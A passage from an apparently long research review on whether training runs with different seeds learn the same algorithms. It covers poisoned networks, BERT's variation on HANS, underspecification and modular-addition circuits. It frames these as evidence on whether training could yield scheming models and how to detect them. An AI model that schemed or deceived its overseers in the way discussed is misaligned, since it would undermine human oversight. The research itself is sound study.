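poisoned loss = (1 − β) × (loss for wrong answers on the training set) + β × (loss for *right* answers on a second, "poison" set)

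The poison set comes from the same source as the training data, and β is the share of poison examples in each batch. This loss trains a network to learn the training examples and fail on others like them. In a test on photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one started from the same weights, and both reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On the test set, the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%, so they disagreed on at least 68.9% of the test images.

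On a toy problem with two categories, Huang and colleagues also paused an ordinary run after every tenth pass through the data and started poisoned training from that point. Each time, they found a nearby network with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The ordinary run passed near all of these networks and finished with 98.5% test accuracy.

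Their explanation is that bad solutions occupy far less of weight space than good ones. They moved the weights of each finished network in 3,000 random directions and measured how far they could move them before the training loss rose above a cutoff. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region around the network. For house numbers, the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. Differences this large are possible because a network has so many weights. If one region is 1% narrower than another in each of a million dimensions, its volume is smaller by more than 4,000 orders of magnitude.

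Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found the same ordering in an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They used a stricter definition of volume, counting only weights that gave nearly the same outputs as the trained network. The poisoned network had the smaller volume at the end of training, though it had the larger volume for much of the run. They think it is probably false that training picks solutions exactly in proportion to their volume, but they endorse weaker versions of the idea. They also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

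Ordinary training misses better solutions as well as worse ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on all 60,000 images in a set of handwritten digits and others on only 1% of them. The networks trained on the full set also fit the small sample, and they were much more accurate on new images. But training on the small sample never produced a network like these, and in that setting they occupied much less volume than the networks it did produce. In some simpler tasks, however, training found solutions with less volume than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions can together take up more volume than a few large ones, so the volume around a single network may not show how likely training is to find a network of that type.

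Training is unlikely to produce poisoned networks because they have so little volume. Whether it is equally unlikely to produce schemers depends partly on why that volume is so small. In the toy problem, the poisoned network put nearly every training example close to a boundary between categories, so a small change in the weights could make the network misclassify examples. A schemer may not need to be so fragile if, as Hubinger argues, deception is a simple strategy. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming.

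The set of models that training can reach also depends on how training starts. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, 2019) trained an image classifier on randomly assigned labels, then on the correct ones, using plain SGD. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 56.0% on the test set, compared with 84.8% for a network that started from random weights. The first stage used the training images but no poison set, and nothing in the second stage rewarded failure. When Liu and colleagues added randomly altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights to the second stage, the gap almost disappeared. The test accuracies were then 94.2% and 94.7%.

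They ran every version with five seeds. With plain SGD, test accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point between seeds, but average accuracy differed by almost 29 points between the two starting points.

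## Same test score, different behavior on unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues had to poison the loss to get networks that fit the training data but failed elsewhere. But ordinary training can produce models with nearly the same test score that behave very differently on other inputs. A well-known example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and went through the data three times. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

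On 9,815 held-out examples from MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and there were 6,526 examples that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

A model can do well on MNLI without relying much on grammar. When one sentence implies another, the two tend to share many words, so a model can answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut fails on a pair such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", where the words are the same but the first sentence does not imply the second.

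McCoy and colleagues tested all 100 models on HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs that expose this shortcut and two similar ones. For this test they treated "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer, so guessing would score 50%. The results varied widely on some kinds of sentence:

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
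| Subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Misleading extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive turned into active ("The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A model that scored 0% on the swapped sentences gave the answer the shortcut predicts every time, since guessing would have gotten about half of them right. The best model avoided that answer in about two-thirds of cases, so even it did not apply the correct rule consistently. All 100 models failed almost completely on passives, and because they hardly differed, comparing seeds would not have revealed that problem.

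Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain kinds of example. McCoy and colleagues showed that it also occurs with a natural dataset that was not designed to be ambiguous. They argue that the loss has many local minima, weight settings that no small change can improve, which are "equally attractive" to the model. On their account, BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favor one of them, so the minimum a run reaches depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also point out that children hear very different sentences and still end up with similar grammars.

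### Two regions of weight space

If the models had settled in different minima, there should be some trace of this in their weights. One way to look for it is to mix two trained networks, *A* and *B*, by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

mixed weights = α × (weights of *A*) + (1 − α) × (weights of *B*)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line through weight space from *B* to *A*. If *A* and *B* have equal loss and the loss never rises above that level along this line, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. If the loss does rise, there is a barrier between them.

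Research on image classifiers had suggested that separate runs nearly always end in the same connected region, at least after researchers match up the units of the two networks. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a different pattern in McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. They compared the five models that scored best on the HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails with the five that scored worst. The best models were connected to one another, as were the worst, but barriers separated the two groups.

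They then sorted all 100 models by the size of the barriers between them and found two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on those HANS sentences, compared with 30.1% for the other 88. Juneja and colleagues had measured the barriers with ordinary MNLI examples, so comparing the models' weights on familiar sentences was enough to reveal a difference in behavior on unfamiliar ones.

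Models in the larger cluster also took shortcuts. They were more likely to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, for example that "If the baker left, the singer stayed" implies "The baker left". A model needs some grasp of grammar to make this mistake, because it has to recognize the clause. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as unaware of it. The seed influenced which shortcut a model preferred, but no seed produced a model that reliably avoided them all.

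Juneja and colleagues used a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, to test whether more training would move models from the worse cluster to the better one. Models near the edge of the worse cluster sometimes drifted toward the better one, but those near its center became more firmly settled there. Changing the training procedure had more effect. When they trained the final classifier on its own before fine-tuning the whole network on MNLI, the strong clustering disappeared.

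The two regions are separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between them on which the loss stayed almost constant, and many models on these paths did badly on HANS. They remark that gradient descent finds the better models even though many worse ones have the same loss. This resembles Belrose and Pope's point that the number of bad solutions does not determine how often training produces one. However, Juneja and colleagues did not measure how much of weight space each kind of model takes up, so the result does not count against arguments based on volume. They did find that sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, predicted a model's HANS score poorly. The poisoned networks were in unusually sharp minima, so the reason they are rare may not apply to models that merely use a shortcut.

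The clusters also differed slightly on MNLI itself, where the smaller one averaged 83.9% and the larger one 84.4%. So the ordinary examples seem to contain a little evidence in favor of syntax, and more of them might have made the smaller cluster rarer. This makes the result weaker evidence for premise 2, that the solutions differ in ways the data did not determine.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked at where in the network the good and bad models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap sentences and used model stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed directly into the later layers of another. If the second network can use what the first one passes on, the hybrid still performs well. They tested all 190 pairs on MNLI. When the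 join was in the first three-quarters of the network, the hybrids lost almost no accuracy. When it was later, hybrids of a good and a bad model became much less accurate, while hybrids of two good or two bad models did not. So the two groups process sentences in compatible ways until the last quarter of the network, perhaps partly because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

### Underspecification

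D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem is widespread. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This matters when those models behave differently in the situations where people want to use them.

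They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the wrong rule helps predict the labels in the training data. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and one image classifier learned to rely on the ink. The ink does help predict the diagnosis in such data, so we would expect every run to use it. With underspecification, the wrong rule fits the training data no better than the right one, and some runs learn it while others do not. Changing only the seed is therefore a simple test for underspecification.

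D'Amour and colleagues applied this test to several systems, using "stress tests" that each check for a particular kind of behavior. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy on normal test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A run's score on the normal photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

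D'Amour and colleagues also ran a stress test for gender stereotypes. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to the same sentence about a nurse, a doctor or another professional. They compared this gap with the percentage of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and it had little relation to how well the model did its main task. So some runs produced models with strong stereotypes, even though a model could rate sentences accurately without them.

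McCoy and colleagues started every model from the same pretrained weights, and they suspected that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning their five BERTs on MNLI, again 20 times each. The models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets, but their HANS scores varied with both the fine-tuning seed and the pretraining seed.

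Five pretraining runs is a small sample, but in *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed. To show how the copies could be used, they built systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested these on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was about the same for every pretraining seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points). They measured bias as the correlation between a system's tendency to link an occupation with women and the actual share of women in that occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds. Some of the variation came from training the pronoun system on top of BERT, but pretraining also contributed a lot.

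A small amount of further training reduced the bias on average, so the architecture alone did not determine it. Sellam and colleagues briefly continued pretraining all 25 models on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and accuracy hardly changed. The correlation still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 across seeds.

They also warn that a difference can look more certain than it is if the analysis ignores how few items were tested. Pretraining on the swapped text from the start seemed to reduce bias a little further. This extra reduction was highly significant when they allowed only for the choice of seeds (*p* = 0.005), but not significant when they also allowed for having tested only 60 occupations (*p* = 0.132).

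### How much of the variation is noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, raises a more general form of this objection. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, but a run's score on some of the images barely predicted its score on the others. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

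The reason is that these networks make their errors almost independently, like coin flips. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 900 of them are so hard that each run has a 50% chance of getting any one right. The number a run gets right will have a standard deviation of √(900 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15 images, or 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. No run is really better than another, because each one is lucky on different images. Jordan also measured a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

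To find out how much the runs really differ, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent coin flips would produce:

real variance ≈ variance of test-set error − (1/*n*<sup>2</sup>) × Σ *e*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of test examples and *e*<sub>i</sub> is the share of runs that get example *i* wrong. Jordan calls the result distribution-wise variance. It estimates how much accuracy would vary between runs with unlimited test examples from the same source. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the distribution-wise standard deviation was only 0.033 points.

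Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, BERT-base, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the distribution-wise standard deviation was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between runs. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning BERT-large was unstable, and some of its runs differed by more than 15 points.

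McCoy and colleagues used BERT-base, so much of the narrow spread in their MNLI scores may be noise, but noise does not explain their main result. Even with only 100 swapped sentences, the standard deviation between models could not have exceeded 5 points if each model had made its errors independently, and it was 17. Jordan proves that distribution-wise variance equals the average covariance between a model's errors on two randomly chosen examples. It is therefore large when a model's errors tend to occur together, as they do when one model applies a shortcut to sentence after sentence and another does not.

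Jordan's own experiments support this reading. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan presents such shifts as an exception to the main finding. Even on sketches, the variation was only about a quarter of a point, so differences on unfamiliar inputs are not always as large as those on HANS.

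### Clusters or a continuum

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. To make a question from "The dog will bark", we move "will" to the front. "The dog who can swim will bark" has two verbs we might move. A linear rule moves the first one and gives "Can the dog who swim will bark?" The hierarchical rule of English moves the verb of the main clause and gives "Will the dog who can swim bark?"

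All the questions in the training data fit both rules. The models also had to copy some statements word for word, and the researchers varied the grammar of these statements. For each version of the data, they trained 50 models with different seeds, and every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. The models strongly favored the hierarchical rule when every copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in "The dog who can swim will bark", but none learned it when no copied statement had one.

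With a mixture of statements, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on questions that distinguish the two rules. Other runs kept switching during training and finished somewhere in between. Qin and colleagues found two clear clusters only when they left out these unstable runs. When the copied statements all had a clause in the middle, the result also depended on how many sentence structures they used. With fewer than 5, the models memorized the structures and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, it reliably led to the hierarchical rule.

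This is close to an ideal test of premise 2, because two rules fit all the training data and many of the models followed one of them without exception. We can infer little from the fact that both rules fit, though, because they fit equally well in every version of the experiment, while the share of runs that learned the hierarchical rule ranged from none to nearly all, depending on training statements that the models only had to copy. Qin and colleagues caution that results from such artificial tasks may not carry over to larger models.

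*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar pattern in many small networks that learned to add and were then tested on longer problems than they had trained on. At many network sizes, the scores of different seeds fell into a high cluster and a low one. This can mislead researchers who train only one network of each size. If the next larger network happens to land in the high cluster, a new ability seems to appear suddenly, while another seed might show smooth improvement.

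The 100 BERTs fall between these cases. Their weights form two clusters, but their behavior changes gradually from one to the other. Juneja and colleagues note that models in the better cluster that are close to the boundary behave a little more like those in the worse cluster. Scores also vary a lot within the better cluster, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Saying only that fine-tuning produced a syntax-unaware model 12% of the time would hide much of this variation. A single rate for scheming could have the same problem if some models had only a slight tendency toward it.

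### Newer models

BERT is a very old model, and even its large version has only 340 million weights. Language models have since become far bigger and more capable, so the wide range of scores on swapped sentences is evidence that seeds can matter this much, but not an estimate of how much they matter today.

Some of the differences shrank quickly. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did much better on the word-overlap sentences. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa repeatedly, they found no clear clusters among the resulting models, although the barriers between them were about as high as before.

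Better pretraining made some differences between runs smaller and others larger. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a stronger image classifier 30 times, after pretraining on a much larger collection of images. The standard deviation between runs fell from 2.4 points with their first classifier to 0.8 with the stronger one on pixelated photographs, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs. Chang and colleagues' 2026 results on jailbreaks show that more recent language models still vary between runs.

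## Whether networks learn the same algorithm for the same task

The 100 BERTs followed different rules on unfamiliar sentences, but BERT is too large for anyone to trace every step from input to answer. Researchers can trace much more of the computation in small networks that learn arithmetic, so studying these is a good way to test whether equally accurate runs use the same steps.

A popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58, and 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on 80% of these questions and kept the runs that also answered all of the other 20% correctly. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to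 control how much information each position in the input takes from the others.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The network first turns each number into a list of learned values, called its embedding. In many trained networks, the embeddings place the 59 numbers on a circle, with number *a* at the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59

The whole number *k* sets the order of the numbers around the circle. When *k* is 1, they are in their usual order, about 6.1° apart.

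Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to add with such a circle, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm:

1. Place both numbers on the circle. With *k* = 1, 40 is at 244.1° and 30 is at 183.1°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 427.1°, which is 67.1° after a full turn. The network does this by multiplying coordinates, because cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
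3. Score each possible answer *c* by how close its angle is to the total. The number 11 is at 67.1°, so it gets the highest score.

Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues found a second method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts in the same way:

1. Place both numbers on the circle.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint between 40 and 30 is inside the circle, at 213.6°, and 0.86 of the way from the center to the edge.
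3. Read off the slice. For every pair of numbers whose answer is 11, the midpoint falls on the same line through the center. The answer 11 therefore corresponds to two thin, opposite slices, at 33.6° and 213.6°. Doubling either angle gives 67.1°, the position of 11.

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, and it makes some questions harder than others. For example, 50 + 20 is also 70, so its answer is also 11. The Clock score for 11 is 1 for both sums, but the Pizza score is 0.86 for 40 + 30 and only 0.03 for 50 + 20. The second score is so low because 50 and 20 are almost opposite each other, which puts their midpoint close to the center, where all the slices meet.

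A single circle is unreliable even for the Clock, because the wrong answer 12 scores 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different values of *k*, so that numbers close together on one circle are far apart on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

### Architecture or seed

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score changes when each of the two embeddings is changed slightly. The Pizza algorithm starts by adding the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

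Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. It is the average spread of that score among input pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by the spread among all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza algorithm, whose score depends on *a* − *b*.

| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Fixed | Learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
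| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The two networks in the first row have different architectures, so the contrast between them is not evidence about seeds. The Clock algorithm needs to multiply inputs, which learned attention lets a network do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and learned. The algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as the learned share increased, and in wider networks the change came at a higher share. But they drew a new share at random for each run, so the experiment does not show how often each algorithm would appear if only the seed changed. The best evidence about seeds comes from a follow-up. Because wider networks still learned the Pizza at higher shares, they looked for a Pizza among very wide networks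 with fully learned attention. "After several tries", one run produced a network that met their definition. The other tries presumably ended differently, which suggests that chance plays a part, but they do not say how many there were or what those networks learned, so readers cannot estimate a rate.

Many runs may have learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met a strict standard for being circular, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

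Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer a reason why circles appear. A network could separate the answers slightly better by spreading them over as many dimensions as possible. But training usually penalizes large weights, and the spread-out arrangement incurs a much larger penalty than a circle, especially when there are many possible answers. In their theory the circle is the normal outcome, so the theory does not explain the many exceptions in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

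### Combining shuffles

The role of seeds is clearer in a related task. The network takes two shuffles of five objects as input and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 possible shuffles.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks solve this by turning each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers. The network multiplies the two matrices and picks the shuffle that best matches the product. There are several basic ways to turn shuffles into matrices, and a network can combine them. The simplest uses a single number, which is +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number. Modular addition is a special case of the same method, in which each circle corresponds to one way of turning numbers into matrices.

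They trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. Most commonly, a network used two of the matrix codes, but some used more, and which codes they used varied from run to run. One code never appeared. They also studied seven tasks of this kind, including modular addition, with four seeds for each, and concluded that every network used the same general method. They call this "weak universality". Under strong universality, every run would also learn the same components.

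It was hard to predict which code a network would learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn codes with smaller matrices, but they often learned codes with larger ones. Two of the codes used matrices of the same size, and networks learned one far more often, even though the other would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Hubinger's argument that training favors deceptive models because their goals are simple depends on knowing what counts as simple for a network, and in this task a reasonable guess about that was partly wrong.

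Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found what they considered a different algorithm. In their account, the network sorts shuffles into sets that share a property, called cosets, and uses them to rule out answers.

One of their neurons, for example, tests whether object 1 ends up in fifth place. The first shuffle moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in some intermediate place to fifth. Object 1 finishes fifth only if these two places are the same. The neuron adds a number for each place, such as 4 and −4, and the numbers cancel exactly when the places match. If the neuron is active, object 1 is not in fifth place. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

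Both teams studied the same architecture and the same task, so they disagree about how to describe the networks, not about what different seeds produce. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such interpretations even in so simple a setting. If two teams can attribute different algorithms to the same kind of network, different descriptions of two runs are weak evidence that the runs differ.

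### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and coset networks all follow one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

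This does not work directly for 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues' solution is to replace exact remainders with closeness on a circle. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the three main circles have *k* = 17, 3 and 44. Neighboring numbers on these circles differ by 7, 20 and 4. If the answer is 11, the numbers within two steps of it are:

- 56, 4, 11, 18 and 25 on the first circle
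- 30, 50, 11, 31 and 51 on the second
- 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 on the third

Each circle leaves several candidates, but only 11 is on all three lists. Real neurons respond to wider ranges, and more strongly to closer numbers, but the principle is the same. McCracken and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of circles a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks they trained with very different moduli fit this pattern.

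The strategy in McCracken and colleagues' paper starts with a random choice of circles, so runs can differ in the same way as Chughtai and colleagues' networks. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The exact cosets that Stander and colleagues found are a special case. McCracken and colleagues did not test the many tasks between modular addition and shuffling, and they present the extension to those tasks as a conjecture.

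The description is also very broad. Its central theorem applies to any network whose neurons respond to the input numbers in regular waves, and McCracken and colleagues say the proof is simple because they defined closeness so generally. Most of the evidence for their account therefore comes from the finding that the neurons are wave-like. In many networks, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves and the network would still get every answer right. This regularity is important, but networks that share it can still differ in many other ways.

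A later paper by several of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), grouped together all the neurons that use the same circle and examined the shape that their combined inputs form across all 3,481 questions. In both of Zhong and colleagues' original networks, the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, the shape was the flat disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses.

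Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. The networks with fixed and learned attention were very similar. In both, neurons responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

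The exception was an architecture without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where each point gives the two numbers' positions separately. Adding the two sets of coordinates flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see the two shapes as versions of one solution.

They have a good case that the names "Clock" and "Pizza" exaggerate the difference, but networks with the two kinds of attention did differ. The differences in where neurons responded most strongly were small, but statistically clear because there were so many networks. On average, the two architectures differed greatly in gradient symmetricity, although the measure could not correctly classify every network. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also responded directly to *a* + *b*, as the Clock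 algorithm requires. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the Pizza network failed completely for certain values of *a* − *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

### The level that predicts behavior

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the steps it takes, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. All networks that have learned addition modulo 59 are the same at the first level, though any two runs differ at the third. The dispute about Clock and Pizza is over how much detail to include when describing the steps. The behavior of undamaged networks cannot settle it, because they give the correct answer for all 3,481 possible inputs.

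The case for scheming depends on what a model does in situations that training did not cover, so a useful description of its algorithm should predict behavior on new inputs. Two runs may behave the same on those inputs even if their neuron activity has different shapes, or follow rules that produce different outputs there even if they have similar parts.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on strings of brackets. The study trained 270 small transformers to label strings as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, like "(())", and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could label all of these strings correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. The two rules disagree on strings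 such as "))((", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of 18 combinations of settings, using five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data. All the networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On the strings that separate the rules, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Many others were in between. With the settings fixed, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could shift the percentage of nesting-rule answers by more than 90 points.

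The settings also had a large effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks were the most likely to learn it. A penalty on large weights made runs more alike, but the rule it favored depended on the number of layers. The seed had the most influence when the architecture and the penalty did not strongly favor either rule.

Some networks judged unfamiliar strings by a rule that does not fit the training data. Among the 30 networks with one layer and no penalty on large weights, 12 learned to count, and the other 18 judged unfamiliar strings only by whether they began with an opening bracket. That rule would get half of the invalid training strings wrong, so these 18 networks must have used something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned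 to suppress it only on familiar kinds of input. If so, a list of simple rules that fit the training data would not have included the rule these networks used on unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its internal activity on ordinary strings. They looked for attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that marked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

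The heads did not always cause the behavior that their presence predicted. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of marking head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but networks with the other type followed it *more* often, so those heads had been making the networks follow the rule less. The change reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar inputs would barely have detected it.

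The result was similar for 79 transformers that learned to turn statements into questions, the task Qin and colleagues had used. The presence of a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "does", predicted whether a network had learned the hierarchical rule, but disabling such heads hardly changed the network's behavior. In both tasks, Li and colleagues already knew the possible rules and had many trained networks to compare. A similar test for scheming would need many models that researchers already knew to be schemers or non-schemers.

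### Several circuits in one network

Researchers can't work out the whole algorithm of a large language model because it has too many parts, so they often search for a small circuit that is enough to perform one task. Two studies from 2026 found that even a single model can yield very different circuits for the same behavior. A mismatch between circuits from two runs therefore may not mean that the runs learned different algorithms.

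Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". The right answer is "Anna". They searched for a small circuit that could do this with every other connection switched off. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits produced the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. They eventually found 20 circuits, including one with three connections, and they could exclude any one of those three and still find a good circuit.

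These circuits are probably not just independent backup copies. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though nearly all of the second circuit remained. So a circuit that can do a task alone may not be enough when the rest of the network is active.

The other study found circuits that looked different but did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits. Each circuit found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least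 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized answer. They confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components in six of these networks, and the tests then correctly identified separate mechanisms.

All of this variation is within a single trained model, so it is not evidence that different seeds lead to different algorithms, and it makes such evidence harder to get. If 20 searches of one model can produce 20 circuits, a difference between one circuit from each of two runs is almost no evidence that the runs learned different algorithms. Researchers would have to extract several circuits from each run and show that circuits from different runs differ more than circuits from the same run. They would also need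 to test the circuits on inputs where possible rules disagree, because circuits that share few connections can still behave the same way.

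## Whether independently trained networks form the same representations

Anyone with a large network's weights can record its internal activity without working out its algorithm, so researchers have compared representations in far bigger models than the ones that learned modular addition.

Comparing neurons across training runs is difficult because they have no shared order. If we shuffle the units in one layer and rearrange their connections to match, the network computes the same function. So there is no reason for the fifth unit in one run to correspond to the fifth in another. One network may also use several units to encode what another encodes in one.

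### Matching neurons one by one

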